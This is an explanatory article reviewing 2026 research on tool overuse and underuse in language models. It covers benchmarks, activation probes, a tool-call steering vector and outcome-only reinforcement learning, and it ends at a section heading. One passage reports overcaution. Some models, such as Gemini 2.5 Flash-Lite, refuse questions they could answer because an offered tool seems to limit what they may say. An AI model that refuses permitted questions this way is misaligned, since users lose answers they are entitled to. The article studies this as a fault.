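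The paper calls the flat pattern a "knowledge epistemic illusion", in which models underestimate what they know. That fits the extra calls at high *p* but not the missing calls at low *p*, which the paper attributes to the opposite error, a model wrongly taking its answer to be correct. A simpler explanation for both is that the decision to call has little to do with *p*. A model that called Python at random would produce the same flat pattern without underestimating anything. The calls show poor discrimination, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model lacks a good estimate of *p* or has one and doesn't act on it.

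The number of calls also shouldn't always fall as *p* rises, because a Python interpreter may not help a model that has no idea how to approach a competition problem. The measured gains peak at fairly low but non-zero values of *p*, so the ideal number of calls would probably rise with *p* at first and then fall.

These experiments cover maths with Python, and the paper acknowledges that search may differ. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models also search more than they need to. They made 0.620 searches per question on average, about 70% more than the 0.364 needed to first reach a correct answer. This overstates the waste, because a model can't know when it first has the right answer and may reasonably check. The paper therefore prefers to measure tokens used per correct answer. In one test, accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then declined,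 while tokens per correct answer rose from 722 to more than 9,000.

### Training a preference for fewer calls

If models call tools too often because they underestimate themselves, correcting the estimate should reduce the calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tests this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The models first attempted each GSM8K training problem 1,024 times. The researchers then built pairs in which the preferred response made at most one call and the rejected response made many.

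Qwen3-8B's average number of calls fell by 0.52, or 22.7%, and ReTool-32B's fell by 2.56, or 82.8%. Accuracy with tools rose by about 1 point for Qwen3-8B and 3 points for ReTool-32B. On GSM8K alone, ReTool-32B's calls per problem fell from 2.5 to 0.5 while its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%, so most of its calls had been unnecessary. The success rate above which Python began to hurt performance rose from 0.8 to 0.95 for Qwen3-8B.

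This is good evidence that a developer can remove many needless calls with little effort, but weaker evidence about why models make them. The pairs reward making fewer calls, which a model could learn without learning anything about what it knows. The preferred response never has more calls than the other, so the pairs don't directly train the model to call when it should have and didn't. A better test would also include pairs where the preferred response has more calls, and check whether calls fell at high *p* and rose where Python helps.

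### An unused tool can still change the answer

GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on its easy GSM8K problems while making only one call per ten problems. If the calls alone had caused the loss, more than four in ten of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. It is more likely that having the tool available also changed some of the answers the model gave without calling it.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 questions in ten subjects that models could answer from memory. Each question was paired with a tool from the same subject that could not supply the answer. For instance, a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather was paired with a weather lookup. The models answered every question both with and without the tool available.

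| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool on offer | Tool called | Correct, after an earlier call | Tool called, after an earlier call | Correct on questions that need the tool | Correct, tool on offer, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 56.0% | 18.8% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
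| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 63.2% | 22.2% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% | 1.0% | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.2% | 2.8% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. Llama's losses look like ordinary overuse, since it called the tool on three-quarters of the questions. Flash-Lite's accuracy fell 76 points, but it called the tool on under 8% of the questions, so at least 68 points of the drop came from questions where it made no call. In one case, it correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok answered every question correctly even though it sometimes called the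 tool.

The effect tended to be strongest when the tool was most closely related to the question. When the tool computed definite integrals and the question asked for an indefinite one, the median model got 37% right, compared with 91% for questions about units of measurement. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. Adding an instruction that tools are optional and don't restrict what the models can answer restored most of the lost answers (last column), which supports this explanation.

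The instruction had mixed effects on questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS called it on 72% of them, down from 94%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by nearly 9 points. But Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and the average across the six models rose from about 80% to 88%.

With an earlier successful call in the same conversation, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but lost another 232. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of those reversals are probably due to chance. Chance would move a score on 500 questions by only a few points, which is too little to explain the main result. A Gemini model marked the answers, but a bias in favour of its own family would have made the Gemini losses look smaller.

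Runs without tools, the usual measurement, showed that Flash-Lite knew 99% of the answers, but they were a poor guide to how it would do once a tool was available. A benchmark that checked only whether it avoided irrelevant calls would have rated it highly. To measure how well a model does when it doesn't call, researchers would need runs in which the model can see the tool but the application forbids it to call.

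### Testing both errors together

*From Knowing to Acting* tests 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 need tools throughout, 398 need none, and 368 mix the two, such as a request for the capital of France and today's weather there. The labels are fixed and come from two language models, which judged each tool against six criteria, including whether it needs live data, private data or heavy computation. A tool that met any of the criteria was labelled external. Three human annotators checked 400 tools and agreed with about 90% of the labels.

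The benchmark compares the set of tools a model calls, *X*, with the set the task requires, *T*. It measures overuse and underuse as

$$\text{overuse} = \frac{|X \setminus T|}{|X \cup T|}, \qquad \text{underuse} = \frac{|T \setminus X|}{|X \cup T|}$$

that is, the unneeded tools called and the needed tools missed, each as a share of all the tools in either set. If a task needs only a weather tool and the model calls that and an encyclopedia, overuse is 0.5 and underuse is 0. On a task that needs no tool, any call gives an overuse of 1. In a separate run, the model marks which tools it needs without using them, so the benchmark can compare its stated judgment with its behaviour.

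| Model | Underuse where tools are required | Called a tool where none is needed | Said it needed a tool where none is needed | Passed the tasks that need no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% | 41% | 6% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 67% | 32% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 59% | 63% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 77% | 71% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 4% | 86% | 55% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% | 55% | 92% | 90% |
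| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 3% | 81% | 75% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 68% | 59% | 59% |

Models that make fewer of one error generally make more of the other. Nine of the 18 models had underuse below 8% on tasks that require tools, and all nine called a tool on at least two-thirds of the tasks that need none. The five models with the fewest needless calls all had underuse of at least 15%. On the mixed tasks, models made both errors. GPT-5.5, for example, had 16% underuse and 34% overuse.

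Models' stated need for tools also differed from their actual use, in both directions. On tasks that need no tool, GPT-5 reported needing one 6% of the time but called one 41% of the time, while Qwen3-235B reported needing one 92% of the time but called one 55% of the time. Reasoning improved the stated judgments more than the behaviour. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B both reported needing tools less often than the standard versions, but made unnecessary calls more often.

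The pass rates cast some doubt on the labels. If the 398 tasks really needed no tools, models that called tools less often should have done about as well on them. But seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, called tools on 41% to 68% of these tasks and passed only about 60% of them. Of the 11 models that passed more than 80%, ten called tools on at least 67%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the calls helped. Running each model on the same tasks without tools would show whether they did.

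*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) finds almost the reverse pattern. The benchmark has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that don't, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Its tools return made-up values that contradict what a model is likely to remember, so it is fair to label the 750 tasks as requiring a call for every model. Of 19 models, 17 made needless calls on at most 1.61% of the tasks that don't require a tool, but skipped between 12% and 29% of the required calls. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, made needless calls on 78% and 98% of the tasks that don't require a tool.

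Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both benchmarks. In *From Knowing to Acting*, it called a tool on 77% of the tasks that need none. In Soni's test, it never called a tool when none was needed, but it skipped 16% of the required calls. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Soni's prompt specifies when to call a tool and when to answer directly. The tasks also differ. *From Knowing to Acting* generates its tasks from descriptions of tools, so a request for a translation can come with a translation tool, and using it is understandable.

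Instructions don't always prevent unnecessary calls, though. Qian and colleagues gave two early agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 GSM8K problems that they could solve without tools, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still ran code seven times and used its file system 35 times, and AgentGPT ran code 16 times. Both took about ten times as long as the underlying model alone.

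### No single bias

Neither a general preference for tools nor general overconfidence can explain these results. A preference for tools would account for ReTool-32B's three calls per easy problem, but not for the required calls that most models skipped in Soni's test, or for Flash-Lite, which neither called nor answered. Overconfidence could explain the skipped calls, but not the calls on easy problems. One model can even err in both directions, as Cheng and colleagues found when Qwen3-8B overused a calculator on arithmetic and underused search on factual questions.

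Individual models tend to call tools at similar rates on different tasks. Wu and colleagues also gave their six open models word problems with large numbers and a calculator, and five of the six called the calculator about as often as they had searched when writing about people and products. Llama 3.2 3B, which had always searched, used the calculator on 97% of the problems, and Mistral, which had never searched, used it on 5%. The exception, one version of Qwen3-30B, searched 95% of the time but used the calculator on only 56% of the problems. These results suggest that much of the decision reflects a general tendency to call tools, which varies between models and shifts with the prompt.

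Differences in how readily models call tools can explain why some make more needless calls and others miss more necessary ones, but not why some models do worse on both. DeepSeek-R1 underused tools more than GPT-5 when they were required and made more needless calls when they weren't. The remaining problem is that models are poor at telling when they need a tool, and the flat call counts in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* suggest that this is common.

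Unnecessary calls and missed calls need different remedies. A blanket instruction or penalty can make a model call less readily, which helps if it calls too often, but it will also suppress useful calls unless the model can tell them from unnecessary ones. A call rate measured with one prompt can't separate the two faults. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy and call frequency under several prompt wordings, which would at least show how much of a model's apparent judgment comes from the prompt.

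## What the model's internal state shows about whether it needs a tool

A model that calls a calculator for 12 + 7, or guesses at a thirteen-digit product, may have no usable estimate of its unaided success rate *p*, or it may have a good estimate that has little effect on whether it writes a tool call. The behaviour would look the same in both cases, but a model without an estimate has to learn which problems it can solve unaided, while a model with a good one only has to act on it. Researchers try to distinguish the two cases by examining the numbers a model computes before it writes anything.

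### How a probe works

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer revises the list. Qwen3-4B uses 2,560 numbers per token and produces 37 versions of the list, counting the input, so 94,720 numbers describe the last token of a prompt.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from those numbers. To build one for tool need, researchers run the model on a set of questions without tools and label each question by whether the model succeeded. They record the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and fit

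$$P(\text{tool needed}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each of them, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to match the labels. With so many weights, a probe could memorise hundreds of labels, so researchers score it on questions left out of its training.

A high score means that a weighted sum of the activations can predict whether the model needs a tool, but the model may not use that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

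### Prompts that discourage calls

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark of 18 environments, each a type of task with its own tools. They cover three questions a model might ask about itself:

- **Can I compute this?** An easy task is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one.
- **Do I know this?** An easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one for the year of the Accord of Velmorath, a treaty that the researchers invented.
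- **Can I execute this reliably?** An easy task asks what a one-line program prints, and a hard one requires tracing a program through 20 or more steps.

Fifteen of the environments have standalone tasks, and the other three have tasks that each chain three dependent steps. Without tools, six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters solved 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

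With tools and a neutral prompt, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 standalone test tasks. Sun and colleagues then tried other prompts, and compared them with a method that uses a probe. These are the average changes from the neutral prompt, in calls per task and in percentage points of accuracy:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | −0.09 calls, −0.3 points | −0.04 calls, −0.7 points | −0.04 calls, −1.9 points | −0.06 calls, −1.0 points |
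| Prompt: tools are expensive, use sparingly | −0.55 calls, −6.3 points | −0.47 calls, −7.9 points | −0.35 calls, −11.1 points | −0.46 calls, −8.4 points |
| Probe chooses the opening sentence | −0.66 calls, −1.1 points | −0.54 calls, −3.4 points | −0.24 calls, −0.8 points | −0.48 calls, −1.7 points |

Telling the models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them to use tools sparingly eliminated many calls, but a large share of these were on hard tasks, where the models usually needed the tool. The probe eliminated about as many calls overall but reduced accuracy by a fifth as much, because it removed more calls from easy tasks and fewer from hard ones.

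Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting worked no better. Combined with the "sparingly" prompt, it reduced tool calls by one per task but lowered accuracy by 19.7 points. With a neutral prompt, it cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. Sun and colleagues present this as their most striking evidence of hidden knowledge, since a probe could still detect the need for a tool in the same model. The example is weak, though, because the model had already identified that need when it wrote that it would call a tool, and its mistake was in the format of the call.

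### Letting a probe choose the opening sentence

Sun and colleagues trained their probe for each model on 900 tasks, labeling each task by the result of a single attempt without tools. On new tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. For most models it was lowest on medium tasks, where a model most needs a good estimate, at 0.83 to 0.91. Training on as few as 90 tasks was enough for an AUROC above 0.81.

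The application acts on the prediction by writing the first sentence of the model's response. If the probe's estimate of need is below a threshold, the response opens with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it opens by stating that a tool is needed. The model continues from there and can still act against that sentence. Raising the threshold reduces the number of tool calls further, so a developer can adjust the trade-off gradually. Reading the probe takes less than a millisecond.

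With the threshold at 0.5, the method cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Change in calls | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −21% | 88.2% → 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | −38% | 89.2% → 88.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | −45% | 93.7% → 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −52% | 94.1% → 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −36% | 79.5% → 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34% | 83.1% → 88.3% |

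The 70B model's improvement probably has little to do with the probe. The model's accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%, with about 2,800 to 3,000 calls, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. The choice of opening sentence therefore hardly mattered, and having any such sentence seems to have helped. When the application forced the model to start immediately with a final answer or a call, the threshold did matter, but accuracy fell to 56% at a threshold of 0.5. The Qwen results are better evidence because accuracy and call counts changed with the threshold as expected.

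Sun and colleagues also tested other signals in place of the probe on Qwen3-4B. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% when they asked the model whether it could manage without tools, and 85.6% when they used the probability that its first token would open a tool call. The model's tendency to call a tool was therefore a poorer guide to whether it needed one than other information in its activations.

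It was also hard to teach a model to use that information through ordinary fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples in which it answered directly when it could and called a tool when it couldn't. After training, its tool calls rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.998 per task.

### From needing a tool to calling one

Cheng and colleagues looked for the point at which the decision goes wrong. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with a search tool. A problem counted as needing a tool if the model failed at least one of ten unaided attempts. The table gives each type of mismatch between need and behaviour as a share of all questions:

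| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Arithmetic: total | TruthfulQA: needed, not called | TruthfulQA: called, not needed | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% |

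These rates are so high that in seven of the eight cases, a model that never called a tool would have had a lower total. But the totals are a poor measure of harm because they count both kinds of error equally. Qwen3-8B's needless calculator calls did almost no harm, while many of the calls that Llama 3.2 3B missed would have corrected a wrong answer.

This strict standard also makes the labels noisy, because two equally difficult problems can easily get opposite labels. Raising the number of attempts from 5 to 15 increased the average share of arithmetic problems labelled as needing a tool from 26% to 35%.

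Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and which gives no credit for always choosing the more common label. On arithmetic, the need probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, scored above 0.4 across many of the middle and late layers in most of the models. The models' actual tool calls were much worse predictors of need, scoring between −0.07 and 0.22 when calculated from the counts behind the table.

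The two probes' weights also give two directions in activation space, one towards "needs a tool" and the other towards "calls a tool". If the need signal fed straight into the decision, these directions should be similar. They were partly aligned in some middle layers, but nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, where the next word is determined. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

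This geometry alone is limited evidence, because two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. And since the models' calls were only weakly related to need, one would expect probes for calls and for need to differ.

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's output as the model's internal judgment. For each question, they compared that judgment with whether the model actually needed a tool and whether it called one. In both models they traced, most errors occurred when the probe was right but the model did the opposite, which they call a knowing-doing gap. The probe was very confident on many of these questions.

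The method makes that result likely, though, because the probe is trained to match the need labels and the model's calls are not. For example, a model might call the calculator at random while its activations encode how many digits each number has. A probe could learn that the model tends to fail on long numbers, and so predict need well. The analysis would then attribute most of the errors to the step from judgment to action, even though the model never made a judgment.

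Intervening on the activations gives firmer evidence about the action direction. Pushing them along this direction reversed at least 94% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic, and between 66% and 99% on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues did not do this with the need direction because, they argue, no output faithfully reflects a model's internal judgment. They describe that part of their evidence as correlational. But a tool call is also an output, and if pushing the activations towards "needs a tool" left the call rate unchanged, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

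They did test what happens when the model has to obey the need probe. On held-out questions, the application forced a call when the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise:

| Model and questions | Mismatch when the model chooses | Mismatch when the probe decides | Mismatch if the model never called (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
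| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Because the model doesn't make the decision in this arrangement, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. For Qwen3-8B, that is less than a quarter of the original mismatch on arithmetic but nearly two-thirds on TruthfulQA. By this measure, the model could fix most of its tool-use errors on arithmetic by making better use of the information in its activations, but on factual questions that information is often missing or hard to extract. The best result is also less impressive next to the last column, which shows that never calling the tool would have cut Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatch to about 14.5% without a probe.

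### A default to call

If need has so little influence, something else must drive the decision to call a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) traced that decision in Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning turned off, by changing one word of the prompt at a time. Given a coding task and a suitable tool, the model often starts a tool call when asked to "write" a function and replies in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" it. They collected 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in such a verb and produced this change in behavior.

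They then copied activations from the "write" version of a prompt into the "discuss" version, one layer and position at a time. Copying the last token's activations at layer 24 made the model open a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt. They averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at that point and called the result the tool-call vector. Adding this vector to the activations made the model open a tool call on all the "discuss" prompts, and subtracting it stopped the calls on all the "write" prompts.

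The vector also worked outside coding. After rescaling, it switched calls on and off in every test with web search, database queries and email, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. It was weaker in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where adding it produced a call on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it removed 37% of the calls.

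The next step was to find out where the tendency to call comes from. A tool-using model's prompt surrounds the request with a scaffold, which consists of role instructions, descriptions of the tools and a template showing how to format a call. Removing parts of the scaffold changed the average probability that the response would open with a call:

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
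|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool descriptions | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Without the format template | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |

The format template made a call almost certain on these tasks, even without tool descriptions. The tool descriptions made the model more responsive to the wording of the request. The default to calling still depends on a relevant task, since the model made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions.

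Requests to "discuss" suppress the model's default of calling a tool. Gong and colleagues broke the computation in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 simpler components and found that the two kinds of request differed mostly in components that work against calling, which are more active when the request is to discuss. Switching off five of these components raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 0% to 25.5%. Components that suppress calling also outweighed those that promote it in the six other models they tested, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

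A default set by the prompt would help explain why call rates differ so much between models and prompts but barely change with *p*. But Gong and colleagues varied what the user asked for, not how well the model could do it. A request to discuss a function doesn't require running code, however capable the model is. They therefore identified a point that an estimate of *p* would have to influence, but didn't test whether it does. To test this, researchers could take questions with known values of *p* and measure whether the activations move along the tool-call vector as *p* falls.

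A model's estimate of whether it needs a tool may not influence its decision much more when it reasons in writing first. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used probes to detect the decision to call a tool before the model's visible reasoning began. Some of that reasoning may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

### Surface cues and self-knowledge

High probe scores don't establish the claim in the title of Sun and colleagues' paper, that models "already know" when to call tools. In both benchmarks, the wording of the question often indicates whether a tool is needed, because hard sums contain long numbers and hard knowledge questions contain invented names. A probe that detected only those features would predict need quite well even if the model knew nothing about itself, and it would make much the same predictions for every model.

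Sun and colleagues checked this by training a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, using the tasks' difficulty levels instead of Qwen3-4B's own results. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original. Training on the model's own results therefore helped, though the second probe had a third fewer training examples. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't rule out surface cues. They also trained probes on three of the five standalone environments of each kind and found similar results on all five, but only two-fifths of that test was on new types of task.

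Real factual questions offer fewer cues, and probes do worse on them. On six sets of search questions, the AUROC for Qwen3-4B was between 0.64 and 0.84. Sun and colleagues still report large reductions in searches on such questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, searches fell by half and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches by 54% on the same questions and left accuracy at 26.0%. The model had been making more than three searches per question, so much of the reduction probably came from searching fewer times per question rather than from recognising which questions needed no search.

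One way to measure how much a probe relies on surface cues is to remove the part of the input needed for a real judgment. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) did this in a logic task where a model judges whether a statement follows from some premises. The model's answers were no better than chance, but a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.962. The probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, so much of its success came from the wording of the statement. When the false statements used the same words as the true ones in a different order, the probe's AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. Activations can therefore contain a real judgment that doesn't appear in the model's answers, but a high AUROC alone doesn't show that they do.

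A more direct test of self-knowledge is to predict one model's success from another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own do, the probe is probably detecting something about the question. On the full test sets, another model's activations usually predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 75% to 80% of questions, so this could happen even if each model's activations held information about its own success that the others' lacked. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations were slightly better predictors for factual questions, typically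 by about 0.02 in AUROC, and no better for mathematics.

This result complicates the comparison between arithmetic and facts. Probes for tool need do best on arithmetic, but the evidence from mathematics suggests that they may be detecting the difficulty of the problem more than the model's own ability to solve it. On factual questions, models seem to have a little private information, perhaps about whether they have retrieved a memory. That the amount is small matches the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that general difficulty accounts for most of a trained model's estimate of what it knows.

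In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict two kinds of difficulty for the same competition problems. Probes predicted how hard students had found the problems with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect ordering, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) also found human ratings easier to read from activations than difficulty measured from models' attempts. General difficulty still can't account for all of the signal, because the probes in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. They also beat classifiers that used only word counts or question length.

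*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. A probe could still distinguish them to some extent before the answer appeared. This suggests that activations also contain information about how a particular attempt is going, which would be useful to a model deciding midway through a problem whether to get help.

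An agent working through several steps must repeatedly decide whether to use a tool. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained a probe on records of such agents to predict, before each step, whether it needed a tool. They labeled each step by the action in the reference record. The probe therefore predicted whether the task called for a tool at that point, which may differ from whether the model would have failed without one.

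The source of the signal may not matter to a developer. People also judge whether a multiplication is too hard to do mentally by its length, and a probe that does the same can avoid unnecessary tool calls. The source matters more for working out what the model lacks. Sun and colleagues' probe learned from 900 labelled results how each model's failures relate to its activations. A model's activations may encode that a number has seven digits even if the model hasn't learned that it starts making mistakes at that length. In that case, part of the knowledge is in the probe, and the model needs training on its own successes and failures as well as a stronger link between its estimate of whether it needs a tool and its decision to call one.

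An estimate made before the model starts work also becomes less useful the longer the model reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. Between the lowest and highest levels, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of the same kind of probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered much of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a more complicated form. But at every level of reasoning, the flexible probe was worse than the first kind at predicting the model's success rate on competition problems. A model that can reason at length might do better to start on the problem and decide whether to use the tool once it sees how the attempt is going.

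## What reinforcement learning does when only the final answer is rewarded

Reinforcement learning can train a model on its own successes and failures, because the reward for a direct answer depends on whether that model gets it right. A model that practises with a search engine should therefore learn which questions it can answer without one. In practice, it can fail to learn this if the reward doesn't penalize searching.

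### Why practice should teach a model its limits

Suppose a developer trains two models on the same demonstrations, in which a stronger model gives the founding date of the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame without searching. One model can already recall the date and the other can't. Both learn to answer directly, so the second model learns to produce a plausible date. If the demonstrations show a search instead, both learn to search, including the one that can recall the date.

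In his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) argued that training a model to imitate demonstrations is not enough to stop it making things up. In examples reported by the technology news site The Decoder, if the training data gives the genre of Star Wars, a model that has already read about the films learns to state what it knows. If the data gives the title of the spin-off about Han Solo, and the model has never seen that title, it learns to answer when it doesn't know. The people who write demonstrations usually can't tell which case applies, and neither can a stronger model that generates them. In Schulman's view, demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt, but it needs reinforcement learning to learn when to do so.

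In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) describes being puzzled for a while about why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations.

Schulman was talking mainly about false statements, but his argument also applies to tools. If a search engine has *q* = 0.90, the same reward pushes the model that knows the museum's date (*p* = 0.98) towards answering directly and the other model (*p* = 0.20) towards searching. If the second model later learns the date, its direct answers will earn more reward and it too will be pushed towards giving them. *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sees the particular strength of reinforcement learning as this ability to fit tool use to each model and question, whereas imitation teaches them all one pattern.

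To apply the lesson to new questions, the model needs some internal signal that separates the questions it tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. The signal doesn't have to be a probability the model can report. The model also has to keep trying both searching and answering directly, since a model that always searches gets no feedback on its direct answers. Tang and colleagues saw attempts without a search nearly vanish early in training, by step 50.

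Schulman's argument also requires the reward to be informative enough for the model to learn where the boundary lies. The reward models OpenAI used in 2023 predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but not by how much. A program that checks answers against a reference avoids that problem, but it doesn't account for the resources a call uses.

### When a call costs nothing

Suppose a model has *p* = 0.90 on a type of question, and *q* = 0.95 with a search. If a search costs 0.10, the model should answer directly, because the gain is only 0.05. Under an outcome-only reward, the search is free, so the model should always make it. If the model searches on a share *s* of its attempts, its average reward is

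$$p + s(q - p) = 0.90 + 0.05s$$

which keeps rising until it searches every time.

Rewarding only the final answer pushes the model weakly but consistently toward searching. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at one of these questions, four with a search and four without. All eight are right about 53% of the time, and such a group provides no learning signal. When exactly one attempt is wrong, the wrong attempt is a direct answer about two-thirds of the time. It gets an advantage of −2.65, while each of the seven correct attempts gets +0.38. Over many groups, training therefore discourages direct answers more than it discourages searches.

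A model that learns to call a tool on harder sums can also start calling it on 12 + 7, because the same parameters control calls on every question. Every advantage on 12 + 7 is zero, so training on that sum does nothing to counter the tendency.

Groups of attempts that teach the model nothing are common. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. One of their training methods discards any group in which the attempts are all right or all wrong, and it discarded 60.7% of groups. In a run with a related method that keeps every group, calculator calls rose from fewer than one per attempt to about one, although the reward depended only on the final answer. The calls were probably useful on average, since this model solved 56.6% of new problems, against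 50.6% for one trained without a calculator. But the demonstrations used before reinforcement learning had also encouraged calculator calls, because Xu and Wang had added one to confirm the original solution where it was already correct.

A model that always calls a tool doesn't need to know anything about its own reliability. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* points out that when calls aren't penalized, a gain of 0.0001 in expected reward is enough in theory to justify one. But training couldn't detect a gain that small, because distinguishing it from luck would take tens of millions of attempts. On questions where a tool helps so little, how often the model calls it will depend on habits learned elsewhere.

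An outcome-only reward can still teach a model to avoid a tool on questions where the tool makes its answers worse. The model needs some self-knowledge to recognise these questions, on which *p* is higher than *q*, but the better the tool, the fewer of them there are. If calls are free and instant for the user, the right policy is to call the tool wherever it helps. That policy becomes a problem when developers train a model as if calls were free and then deploy it where they aren't. Abstention is subject to a similar mismatch between training and deployment, and it can disappear in training because it earns the same zero as a wrong answer.

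### The standard recipe for search

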